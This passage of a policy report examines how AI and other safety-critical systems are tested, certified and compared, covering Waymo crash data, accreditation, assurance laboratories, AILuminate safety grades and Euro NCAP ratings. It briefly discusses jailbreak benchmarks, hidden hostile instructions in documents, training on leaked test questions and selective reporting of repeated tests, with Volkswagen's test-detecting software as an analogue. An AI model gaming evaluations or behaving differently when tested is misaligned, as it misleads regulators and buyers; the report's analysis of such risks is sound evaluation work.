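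Critics of such comparisons mostly object to the human figures. The researchers raised the human injury rate to account for crashes that police never recorded, which also makes Waymo look better, but this adjustment explains little of the result. Federal researchers estimate that about a third of injury crashes go unreported. If the human rate were a third lower, the 96% reduction at intersections would still be about 94%.

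Critics also say the average human driver is too easy to beat, partly because many people drive old cars without modern safety equipment. In an earlier comparison by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, the age of the cars made little difference. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than human drivers of recent models. Both human groups include drunk drivers, so neither comparison tests Waymo against sober ones. The average is still the right baseline for predicting how many injuries a city would avoid if robotaxis replaced a representative sample of its traffic.

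Matching by location and road type may also miss differences in weather or time of day. Waymo wrote the study, and while outsiders can check the crashes against the federal reports, they have to trust the company's own mileage figure.

The data cover too few miles to show whether Waymo's vehicles cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate for human drivers, 56.7 million miles would result in only 0.6 deaths on average. Even over 200 million miles, a total Waymo has since passed, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about an 11% chance of causing no deaths.

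The study is strong evidence that Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than average drivers on the streets they served. It provides much less evidence about freeways, because nearly all the driving was on surface streets. It also combines results from many software versions, so a bad update near the end would hardly have changed the average.

### Recalls, suspensions and rollbacks

In a vehicle recall, the manufacturer must report a defect and repair it free of charge. For a robotaxi company, the repair may be a software update to its own fleet, which it can install before it files the recall report. Regulators and the public can learn from the report what went wrong, but it does not prove that the repair works. Waymo's cars drove into another closed freeway work zone about five months after the company recalled them for doing so.

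Showing that a repair has worked can take a long time. Suppose the cars used to enter one in every 500 closures they met, and the company says it has cut this to less than one in 5,000. By the 3/p rule, it would need about 15,000 closures without a failure to support the claim with 95% confidence. Staged closures on a track and in simulation could provide many of these, as long as they resembled real ones.

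A suspension protects people while the company collects this evidence, and it can be limited to some uses. California's freeway ban still let Waymo's cars drive on surface streets, where their safety record is strongest. A ban on all driving would probably have put some passengers back into cars with human drivers, who crash more often.

A country that uses UN type approvals can notify the authority that approved a vehicle if it finds vehicles that depart from the approved design. It may also ban their sale on its territory until the manufacturer corrects the fault. These powers give some protection to countries that accept foreign approvals, but they don't cover cars that match their approved design and are still dangerous.

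For medical software, the simplest remedy is often to return to the previous version. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers whether their change control plans include criteria for a rollback, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) advises makers to include them. A rollback works only if the update caused the problem. If a clinic has replaced its camera, for example, the old version may fail too, and the clinic will have to send patients to a specialist until the maker adapts the software. A bank that withdraws a credit score also needs another way to decide on loans, which it should have tested beforehand.

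### How far monitoring can replace testing

The case for relying on monitoring is that some failures are too rare to find in a trial of practical size. If software seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial with 900 patients will probably miss the fault, while use on a million patients a year would produce about 100 cases. Requiring a trial large enough to find the fault could keep a useful product off the market for years.

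This kind of monitoring finds a problem only after someone has been injured. The number of injuries before then depends less on how rare the failure is than on how often someone recognises and reports it. If every failure is reported, the company learns of the problem after one injury, but if only one in 20 is, an average of 20 people are harmed before the first report. Monitoring is therefore more suitable for driverless cars, whose crashes are hard to miss, than for diagnostic software, whose missed cases may look like the normal course of a disease.

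Some monitoring can find faults before they hurt anyone. A hospital can run a new version in the background while doctors keep using the old one, then have an expert review the cases where the two disagree. This finds new errors with little expert time, though it misses any that both versions make. The method works less well for driving, because a record of what a car would have done doesn't include how other drivers would have responded. Road authorities can instead count warning signs, such as entries into closed lanes, and act before one leads to a collision.

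Monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for testing when a few hundred or a few thousand trials could find a failure, because the company would be using its customers to discover something it could have learned beforehand. Monitoring is often the only way to find rarer failures, but a regulator can limit the harm by starting with a small deployment, checking that reports arrive, and agreeing with the company in advance on how many failures will stop the service. Harvey adds that monitoring will help patients only if someone enforces and funds it. Regulators should settle who will do both before they accept less testing in exchange for a promise to monitor.

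## Who carries out the assessment and who checks the assessor

A regulator that accepts test results or monitoring reports has to decide whose to accept. The developer knows the system best but gains the most from a good result. Outsiders have less to gain, but they may not have access to the training data, and the developer often pays them.

### Five possible assessors

| Assessor | Independence | Access | Skill | Who pays |
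|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | None | Full | Knows the system, but not always the place of use | The developer |
| A separate team in the same firm | Partial | Usually full | Often high in large firms | The same firm |
| A commercial certifier | Separate company, but wants repeat business | Whatever the contract allows | Varies | Usually the developer |
| A government laboratory | No sales to protect, but open to political pressure | Whatever the law or an agreement allows | Can be high, but industry may pay experts more | Taxpayers, or companies through fees |
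| The hospital or bank that will use the system | Separate from the seller, but may already have committed to buying | Its own cases, rarely the model's inner workings | Knows its patients or customers | The hospital or bank |

When developers pay for certification, a certifier that fails many products can lose customers to a more lenient one. A reputation for leniency eventually makes a certificate worthless, but buyers may not learn of the leniency until a product has harmed someone. A separate assessment team within the developers' firm has no customers to lose, but it answers to the same chief executive as the developers. Banks try to protect such teams through effective challenge. American law lets carmakers certify their own vehicles with no outside assessor.

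A hospital that tests software on its own patients can find faults that appear nowhere else, but the work is expensive. Brian Anderson heads the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit group of health systems, technology companies and others. He said one of the country's best-resourced hospitals was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*.

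The result of an assessment can depend on how much access the assessor has. Suppose a developer tests a system on 1,000 images, 200 of which were also in its training data. The system gets all 200 of those right and 80% of the others, so it scores 84%. An assessor who reads only the test report will accept that figure, but one who can compare the test images with the training data will find that the true figure is 80%. Developers often refuse such access to protect commercial secrets, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). They may also be unsure what an assessor needs and fear handing over too much.

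### What accreditation covers

Accreditation is a check on the assessor. A national body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), examines whether a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent, usually against an international standard.

ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, requires competent staff, suitable equipment, an estimate of the uncertainty in each measurement where relevant, and records that let someone retrace a result. A laboratory must verify that it can perform a published method properly and validate any method it invents or adapts.

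ISO/IEC 17065 sets rules for organisations that certify products. They may not act as consultants on the products they certify, and the person who decides on a certificate must not have carried out the evaluation. This prevents assessors from approving their own work, but the manufacturer can still pay for the assessment.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that audit AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. These add to the general standard for management-system auditors (IEC, 2025). They cover skills, independence, confidentiality and process, according to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. ICAEW points out that an audit needs knowledge of AI, auditing, ethics, law and the client's industry, a combination one person rarely has.

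None of these standards establishes that a particular AI test is valid. Two accredited laboratories could test Epic's first sepsis model using billing codes, follow the same written method, and both report an AUROC of 0.80. Their agreement would not show whether the model warns doctors early enough. ISO/IEC 17025 comes closest because it has rules on validating new methods. But while a chemist can check a method for measuring lead on a sample with a known amount of lead, nobody has a set of patients whose sepsis began at a known minute. For a published method, the laboratory mainly has to show that it can carry out the method, even if the method measures the wrong thing.

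### Breast implants and diesel cars

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received its implants before they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews. The German company TÜV Rheinland had audited PIP's quality system as its notified body.

TÜV Rheinland says in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants, and that PIP gave TÜV Rheinland's auditors extensive false paperwork. French criminal courts found that TÜV Rheinland was a victim of the fraud. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that, under the rules of the time, a notified body had no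 general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at business records. It had to act only if evidence suggested that a device might not comply.

A simple comparison of how much approved gel PIP bought with how many implants it made might have exposed the fraud. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported that a French appeals court said that year that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the two. In 2023 France's highest court quashed the 2021 appeal rulings in whole or in part and sent the case to another court. The 2021 ruling therefore did not settle whether TÜV Rheinland was liable, but the comparison is still a good check.

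After the scandal, the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments* (2013) advised notified bodies to visit manufacturers without notice and to compare the quantities of crucial raw materials and finished products. The recommendation created no new obligations, but the EU's 2017 device regulation required unannounced audits at least once every five years.

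An assessor of AI could similarly compare the number of trials a developer reports with the number in its computing logs. If a company reports one test of 3,000 trials but its logs show 42,000, it may have run the test 14 times and reported only the best result. Inspecting the logs without notice would make it harder for the company to alter them beforehand.

Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests that laboratories had carried out correctly. In these tests, a car follows a set pattern of speeds on rollers, with its steering wheel still. Volkswagen's software used clues like these to detect the test and switch on the full emission controls. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by driving cars on roads with portable instruments, and US authorities made the cheating public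 in 2015. The EU has required on-road tests for new car models since 2017. Work on those tests began before the scandal, but the scandal made the need for them much more obvious.

For AI, the equivalent of a road test is a sample of real cases taken without warning the supplier. Suppose a model makes 20 serious errors in 1,000 discharge letters during an official test, but 60 in 1,000 letters from a working hospital. The hospital's cases may be harder, which the assessor can check by running the same 1,000 cases through the official test set-up. If the model again makes about 60 errors, the cases are harder, but if it makes 20, its behaviour depends on where it is running. In that case, the official test is a poor guide to how the model performs in use.

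### A team assesses its own system

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, document a good-faith self-assessment. Their system reads emotions from faces for an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. They used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, that covers six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For lack of time, they assessed only reliability and fairness, and left out other areas with a similar level of risk.

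The team first rebuilt an older open-source model that classifies faces as angry, fearful, calm or surprised. It was right 54% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its average confidence was only 27%, so it was giving all four emotions almost equal probability. The original documentation reported the model's accuracy but not its low confidence. The training data also had no information on age, race or sex, so nobody could check whether the model worked equally well across these groups.

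The team then built a larger model, added images and used software to label the people in them by age, race and sex. Accuracy rose to 68%, above the required minimum of 60%, and average confidence rose to 79%. The two accuracy figures come from different sets of images, so easier images may explain part of the improvement. If 79% is the average over all its answers, the new model is overconfident, because it is right only 68% of the time. Autischer and colleagues, however, treat the higher confidence as a sign of reliability.

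Accuracy was almost 70% for white people and 62% for Black people, but only 46% for people aged 70 and over. The team could not find more training images of older people, and said that older people were not the installation's main audience. Autischer and colleagues acknowledged that a developer would have to fix this weakness before certifying the system for other uses, but still concluded that the differences between groups were acceptable and that the model passed on fairness. An outside assessor might well have accepted the explanation, but would probably have restricted the certificate to younger audiences.

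The exercise improved the system and produced documentation that could help with a later legal assessment. It did not establish conformity with the EU's AI Act, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard and completing it does not replace the Act's own assessment procedure. Self-assessment might not have been allowed for this kind of system. The Act lists emotion recognition with biometric systems, whose providers need a notified body unless they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications.

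### Assurance laboratories in the United States

Many hospitals cannot test AI themselves and may not trust the seller's results. Shah, Halamka, Saria and colleagues (2024), in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, proposed a public-private network that would test health AI and share the results widely. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose leaders co-wrote the article, planned about 30 laboratories. In *Building Trust in Health AI*, CHAI promised that the results would be public and that the laboratories would conform to ISO/IEC 17025, to help ensure they were competent and free of commercial conflicts of interest.

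The first service CHAI certified, in May 2025, fell well short of this. BeeKeeperAI offered to test heart-failure models on patient data from two medical schools, Mount Sinai and Morehouse, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*. The developer pays for the test and decides whether to publish the result, so hospitals may see only the good results. Mount Sinai, which supplies some of the data, is also an investor in BeeKeeperAI. CHAI requires certified services to disclose conflicts of interest, but disclosure does not remove them. The service cannot test a model on a particular hospital's own patients, and no developer had a model in testing when it launched.

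By then, CHAI had given up on the national network. Anderson now calls the idea a mistake and says hospitals turned out to be more interested in monitoring AI after buying it than in tests beforehand. Most of the companies CHAI brought in as partners in 2025 help hospitals manage their AI. One partner told Fierce Healthcare that in February 2026 CHAI asked its partners to stop describing themselves as certified by CHAI.

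The plan had also met strong political opposition. Critics said that large companies in CHAI, such as Google and Microsoft, could use the laboratories to keep smaller competitors out of the market. Gizmodo reported that a Republican member of Congress saw "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture". In October 2025 the deputy health secretary and the head of the FDA wrote that they would not make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories. The worry about large companies is reasonable, because a firm should not help to write the test its rivals must pass. But without public money, a laboratory must rely largely on fees from developers, who have an interest in the result, or from hospitals, and small hospitals may be unable to pay.

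Smaller schemes have adopted parts of the idea. The American Heart Association is working on a laboratory to test AI that predicts heart disease and related conditions. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, launched a voluntary certificate for the responsible use of AI. It covers matters such as governance, monitoring and staff training but does not validate any product, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. In August a New Jersey health system became the first to earn the certificate, according to Hughes (2026) in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*.

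Hughes (2026) reports in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* that by December states were setting up their own sandboxes for testing healthcare AI, and that Anderson thought the industry's biggest obstacle was still a lack of proof that the tools work.

### The UK's plan for outside assessors

The UK government has started with the assessors. In its 2025 roadmap, it counted more than 524 companies offering AI assurance, which covers testing, auditing and related services, but found the quality of their work unclear. None of the existing certificates of skill in AI assurance came from an organisation accredited by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS).

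The UK government considered certifying individual assessors, certifying particular processes such as bias audits, and accrediting whole firms. It chose to work towards certifying individuals. It judged the market too immature for the other two to be of much use yet, because the technical standards are unfinished and certifying a process now could suggest a consensus that does not exist. It also worried about cost. Under an established scheme for certifying cybersecurity products, approval took an average of six months to a year, and many firms opted out because of the expense. Its plan did not cover certifying AI products.

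In June 2026 the government launched a consortium led by BCS, the professional body for IT, to run for an initial year. The consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills assessors need, and map the information developers should give them. All three tasks were still under way in September, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). The UK's national measurement laboratory had also launched a Centre for AI Measurement to develop common ways to measure AI systems. The government had planned to open an £11 million fund for new assurance methods in the spring, but techUK still described it as about to open.

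Starting with people makes sense if expertise is the main shortage, and it does seem scarce. Firms told the government that they struggle to find staff, and a speaker at an event reported by ICAEW said that no university course teaches the work. But even a well-trained assessor needs a valid test, so the measurement centre may matter more than the code of ethics. Some consortium members also stand to gain from the market's growth, since BSI sells certification and UKAS charges for accreditation.

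### Paying for independent tests

A fixed fee for an outside test is hardest on small firms. A $200,000 assessment would take 10% of annual sales from a company that sells $2 million of software a year, but 0.1% from one that sells $200 million. A regulator could instead charge every company 0.5% of its sales, which would be $10,000 for the smaller company and $1 million for the larger. If the regulator also chose the laboratory, the laboratory would have no reason to please the developer. Large companies would object that they were subsidising their competitors, and the regulator would need enough expertise to recognise a bad laboratory.

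More funding would not immediately solve the shortage of experts. If two specialists need three months to assess one system properly, 100 specialists can assess 200 systems a year, but the FDA alone authorised 295 AI devices in 2025. Independent assessors should therefore start with systems that act without a person checking each result, such as autonomous diagnostic software and driverless cars, and with models that many hospitals or lenders share.

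For other systems, regulators could accept a company's own tests and have an outsider repeat a random sample of them. If the outsider repeats one test in ten, a company that falsifies one report a year has only a 41% chance of having a false report checked within five years. This would deter cheating only if the penalty were much larger than the cost of an honest test.

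## Comparing systems through shared evaluation frameworks

An outsider who repeats a company's test can show whether the company reported its result honestly. But a hospital choosing between two products can't rank them by their scores if the makers tested them on very different patients, even if both reported their results honestly. Standards bodies, governments and industry groups have set up shared frameworks, in which many organisations use the same terms, methods or test data. Most frameworks for AI still don't standardise enough of the evaluation to allow systems to be ranked.

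### What a framework can share

A framework can standardise vocabulary and reporting, the test procedure, or the test data and pass mark. Each allows a different kind of comparison, as with retinal software:

| What is shared | Example | What a buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and reporting | Every maker reports sensitivity, specificity, number of patients and software version in the same form | See whether two results are comparable at all |
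| Test procedure | Every maker recruits patients at routine check-ups and has three experts grade the photographs | Compare results roughly, if the patients were similar |
| Test data and pass mark | One laboratory runs every product on the same photographs | Rank the products for those patients and see which ones pass |

A framework can also set a common pass mark without using common data, as the Basel back-test does. A supervisor can then treat banks consistently without learning which bank has the best model.

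### Why separate scores mislead

Suppose a device has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, it flags 90 of the sick and 90 of the 900 healthy, so 50% of its alarms are right. If only ten have the disease, it flags nine of them and 99 of the 990 healthy people, so only about 8% of its alarms are right. A maker that tested at a specialist clinic could therefore report 50%, while a competitor that tested an identical device where the disease is rarer could report 8%.

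The same effect explains why 60% of the patients flagged by AEYE-DS had retinal disease, compared with 73% for IDx-DR. With the same accuracy, AEYE-DS would have reached about 78% if the disease had been as common in its study as in the IDx-DR trial.

A reader can make that correction from published numbers, but differences in severity are harder to correct for. Suppose device A finds 95% of severe cases and 70% of mild ones, while device B finds 97% and 75%. B is better at both. If 80% of the cases in A's trial are severe, A's overall sensitivity is 90%. If only 20% of the cases in B's trial are severe, B's is 79%. The better device appears 11 points worse, and a buyer cannot detect the mistake unless both makers report how severe their cases were.

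The alarm threshold matters too, because two equally good models with different thresholds will each lead on one measure, sensitivity or specificity. A fair comparison therefore needs:

- the same intended use, because software that advises a specialist and software that replaces one have different jobs
- the same sample of cases, or samples with a similar mix of severity, equipment and people
- the same reference answer, since changing the definition of sepsis moved one model's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94
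- the same rule for setting the decision threshold, such as the score at which each product reaches 90% specificity
- a recorded version of each product, which should be the version on sale

A 2021 study in *Diabetes Care* by Aaron Lee and colleagues met most of these conditions. The researchers ran seven retinal screening algorithms from five companies on the same images from almost 24,000 American veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. They did not disclose which algorithm had which score, so the study was a strong warning about the market but could not help a hospital choose a product.

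Using identical cases also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose one model answers 84% of 500 questions correctly and another answers 81%. If they answered different questions, the margin of error on the difference would be almost five points, and the lead could easily be luck. If they answered the same questions, and only the first model was right on 25 of them and only the second on ten, the margin would be 2.3 points, and the three-point lead would be unlikely to be due to chance.

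### Principles and procedures

In January 2025, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, which coordinates rules among regulators from the United States, the EU, Japan and elsewhere, published ten principles of good machine-learning practice. They cover the product's whole life, from understanding its intended use to monitoring it after release. Several matter for fair comparison: test patients should represent the intended population, test data should be independent of training data, and the reference answer should suit the purpose. Under another principle, makers should assess the doctor and the software together where they work as a team. The principles give regulators in different countries a common list of questions, but they include no test data or pass marks, so two makers could follow all ten and still publish results that can't be compared.

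ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, are developing a series of standards on testing AI, numbered 42119. Part 2, published in November 2025, explains how to apply existing software-testing standards to AI and how to choose techniques according to risk (ISO/IEC, 2025). Part 3, on verification and validation, has taken longer. Its first draft went back to the committee in October 2025, and a second reached the approval stage in February 2026, according to the project record at Serbia's standards institute.

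Part 8 matters most for comparing language models. It covers systems that take a text prompt and produce text, and includes methods for interpreting results. Singapore proposed it, and IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) says it will make results more reproducible and comparable. In June 2026 ISO/IEC still listed it as under development. Even when finished, it will standardise the test method, so two laboratories could follow it with different questions and get different scores.

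In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). A companion report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, shows how to estimate the difficulty of each question and separate the sources of variation in a score. For example, if a model's answers to the same question hardly vary but its success differs greatly between questions, an evaluator should add questions instead of repeating the old ones.

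Government evaluators in several countries have also begun to agree on procedure. In July 2026, their international network, NAAIMES, issued a best-practice document on automated evaluations (NAAIMES, 2026). The document does not cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results, the two steps where evaluators are most likely to differ.

### Singapore's pilots

Singapore has more practical experience than most countries. Its AI Verify programme began in 2022 with a testing framework and software toolkit, and now also covers applications built on language models. From February to May 2025, a pilot paired 17 organisations using such applications with 16 specialist testing firms, according to *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. A permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, followed on 7 July 2025. Each test lasts up to three months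 and ends with a published case study or report.

By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). In one test, Changi General Hospital worked with Guardrails AI to test a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about treatment guidelines and doses. In another, the technology arm of Thailand's Kasikornbank tested an internal chatbot in Thai, English and mixtures of the two.

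These pilots are a good way to find out what a test should cover. A standard English benchmark would not show whether the Thai chatbot can understand an employee who switches language halfway through a question. But the pilots produce case studies, which nobody could use to rank the hospital's chatbot against the bank's. The sandbox also gives no regulatory approval. Singapore announced a programme on 18 May 2026 to make testing more consistent by accrediting AI testers.

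### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate is closer to a common test. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of technology companies, universities and others, launched it on 4 December 2024. It gives a chatbot prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and specialised advice. A grader made up of several language models then flags replies as breaking the rules. The companies whose models were graded did not see the official prompts or the grader in advance, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024).

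The grade depends on how the chatbot compares with a reference system built from two small, freely available models. "Good" means between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violations as the reference, and "Poor" means more than three times as many. Only "Excellent" has a fixed limit, with violations in fewer than 0.1% of replies. In the first English results, published in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, four of 15 systems were Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Those models date from 2024, so the grades are of little use for judging current products.

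The results show why a comparison must specify the whole configuration. Two Mistral models received a grade of Fair on their own and Good when a filter checked their output. A bank that bought one of these models after seeing the higher grade, but did not install the filter, would have a less safe system than the one MLCommons tested.

A system's relative grade can also change when the system does not. Suppose a chatbot breaks the rules in 8% of replies and the reference system does so in 10%, which earns the chatbot a grade of "Good". If MLCommons later adopts a safer reference with a rate of 4%, the same chatbot has twice the reference rate and its grade falls to "Fair". This gives developers a reason to keep improving, but if a regulator required a "Good" grade, its safety limit would depend on how safe other systems on the market were.

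MLCommons has since added French and begun testing resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. In its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 of 39 systems received a lower grade under attack than in the ordinary safety test, six of them by two grades. On the published scale, "Good" covers violation rates from 7.7% to 23.1%, so one system graded Good could break the rules three times as often as another. MLCommons withheld the systems' names because the test was still in development.

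The next step is a risk label for non-specialist buyers, which MLCommons (2026) announced in February with backing from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Google and Microsoft make some of the models that AILuminate has graded. Their backing does not make the grades wrong, but the label will need rules that deny backers access to the official prompts and a say in the decision to publish. MLCommons warns that the benchmark uses artificial single prompts and has substantial uncertainty, limitations that a simple label could easily hide.

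### Star ratings for cars

Euro NCAP, a European consumer-testing programme, has published comparative safety ratings for cars since 1997. It cannot approve or ban a car. EU law sets the minimum safety standard, and the ratings give buyers a reason to prefer cars that exceed it.

Euro NCAP's original frontal test drove a car into a barrier at 64 km/h, while the legal test used a similar barrier at 56 km/h. Sensors in a dummy measured the load on each part of the body. A chest compression of 22 mm or less earned four points and 50 mm or more earned none, with a sliding scale between them, so 36 mm earned two points. The legal limit at the time was also 50 mm, so a car could pass the legal test and still score nothing for the chest.

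Euro NCAP later combined its results into one star rating with a minimum score in each area. A car that protects its driver very well but pedestrians poorly cannot earn five stars. The minimum scores avoid a problem with health benchmarks that add up points, where a dangerous reply can outscore a safer one. Since 2026 the areas have been safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety.

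Euro NCAP makes its tests harder as cars improve, and now revises them every three years. The Fiat Punto earned five stars in 2005 but zero when it was retested in 2017, by which time the requirements included newer safety technology. Buyers therefore have to compare ratings from the same period. Comparisons of crash protection also work best between cars of similar weight, because a heavier car has an advantage in a collision with a lighter one.

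Evidence that Euro NCAP ratings predict injuries is mixed. Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall studied Swedish collisions between two cars (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2010) and found that people in five-star cars had a 68% lower risk of death than people in two-star cars, with a wide margin of 32 percentage points either way. Their risk of serious or fatal injury was 23% lower, and their risk of any injury was 10% lower. Segui-Gomez and colleagues found much weaker evidence in a 2007 study of British crash records. They compared Euro NCAP's score for each part of the body with injuries to that part, and found a clear link only for the pelvis, thigh and knee in frontal crashes.

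The two studies do not directly conflict, because a star rating combines many measurements, which can make it more reliable than the score for one body part, and the British researchers also had the harder task of separating injuries by body region. Together, the studies support using the stars to tell a very good car from a poor one, but they give little reason to choose between two five-star cars on a small difference in points.

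MLCommons cites car ratings as a precedent for AI, noting that the share of five-star cars in one large market rose from almost nothing to more than 86%. This rise is good evidence that manufacturers respond to ratings but weaker evidence of safety, because manufacturers can also improve a score in ways that do not help in real crashes. AILuminate does not yet have an equivalent of the Swedish study, which would need to check whether companies using higher-graded chatbots have fewer harmful incidents.

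### Public or secret questions

Publishing a test lets outsiders find wrong answers, unfair questions and missing hazards, but companies also learn exactly what to optimise. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body that rates cars, tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings for a crash at the driver's front corner. Only one would have earned a good rating on the passenger's side. The published test had covered the driver's side for several years, and some manufacturers had strengthened only that side.

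Training on the test questions is an even easier way to improve a language model's score. A small leak can matter a lot once models become good, because most questions no longer distinguish between them. Suppose two models both answer 900 easy questions correctly, but one gets 80 of 100 hard ones right and the other gets 60, for totals of 98% and 96%. If 20 of the hard questions that the weaker model missed leak into its training data, it can match the stronger model's score without becoming more capable. Esposito and Zhang argue that replacing such questions becomes more expensive as models improve, because fewer experts can write them, and that private test makers will invest too little because much of the benefit goes to others. They therefore favour public funding.

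Keeping test questions and answers secret also has drawbacks. A developer may lose points because an official answer is wrong and not learn why, and buyers have to trust whoever holds the questions. However, secrecy can also help prevent misuse. International evaluators advise withholding some cyber test data and jailbreak details for this reason, according to a summary by UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute.

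Hybrid designs try to combine the benefits of public and private prompts. AILuminate has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private official ones in each language, according to MLCommons. Developers can see what kind of behaviour the test covers, but not the official prompts. Comparing results on the two sets can also expose training on the practice prompts. If the sets are equally hard and a model breaks the rules in 2% of practice replies but 6% of official ones, chance is a very poor explanation. With so many independent prompts, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about half a percentage point.

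A trusted laboratory can hold the secret part of a test. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST launched a programme of this kind in July 2026 to test models on unseen data, starting with models that process both images and text. If the laboratory sends its questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to record them, so it is safer to run the model on the laboratory's machines. The laboratory should also limit repeat attempts, because the developer learns a little about the test from each score.

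Outsiders still need a way to check the questions. The laboratory could show them to independent experts in confidence and publish each batch after retiring it. If it replaced a quarter of the questions every year, outsiders would see every question within four years. It would need to keep some old questions in each new test, or nobody could tell whether a lower score meant a worse model or a harder test.

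### One framework or a test for each sector

Supporters of a common framework argue that separate tests are wasteful and confusing. MLCommons told the Financial Stability Board in its *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026) that AI suppliers cite their own evaluations while banks build their own, so examiners have little they can compare. It asked for shared ways to describe what an AI agent may do, where it operates and what controls surround it, and for every result to include a system version and an expiry date. Sharing tests would also save money. If a realistic test costs $2 million to build, 50 banks could share it for $40,000 each instead of spending a total of $100 million on separate tests. MLCommons would benefit from more demand for its benchmarks, but the lack of comparable evidence is a real problem.

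The case for sector-specific tests is that the same term can cover very different failures. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, argues in *Building a Shared Benchmarking Framework for AI in Financial Services* (2025) that generic benchmarks cannot adequately address the sector's problems with compliance, trust and systemic risk. AILuminate's category for specialised advice, for example, counts medical or financial advice as a violation if the reply has no disclaimer. A reply that recommends ten times the correct dose and adds "consult your doctor" could avoid a violation in that category, although a hospital would regard it as one of the worst possible errors.

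The two sides differ less in practice than in their arguments. MLCommons has set up a group to develop tests for finance, and American finance has adapted a general framework instead of starting afresh. NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A version for financial firms, which ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported in February, keeps those functions and adds 230 controls, according to Illinois Lawyer Now (2026). These are management controls, so a bank could have all 230 in place and still have no score to compare with another bank's. ISO and IEC are considering a similar compromise for benchmarks. A draft from the Bureau of Indian Standards describes a report on whether test requirements could vary with a system's complexity and context of use.

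All sectors can share much of the testing process. A hospital, a bank and a taxi company can record versions, report uncertainty, protect secret data and check testers' competence in the same way. They can also share some tests of general-purpose models. For example, following a hostile instruction hidden in a document is a fault that matters whether the document is a patient's record or a loan application.

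The cases, reference answers and pass marks have to be specific to each use. Comparing the safety of a credit score with that of retinal software serves no purpose, and an average of their accuracy would be meaningless. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than its weakest necessary piece of evidence, a rule that helps to combine shared and local evidence. If a hospital's assistant has excellent results on shared tests of hidden instructions but has been tested on drug doses in only ten letters, the claim that it writes safe discharge letters is only as strong as the evidence from those ten letters.

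Sector tests are most useful where several products do the same job, as with retinal software, mammography software and credit scores sold to many lenders. For each of these, a laboratory could publish results by product name, showing how the products perform beyond the legal minimum. Testers could also run driverless taxis through the same staged work zones, even in countries that accept one another's vehicle approvals. A model that one bank builds for its own farm loans has no direct competitor, so a ranking would add little, but the bank could still use the shared procedure to check whether this year's version is better than last year's.
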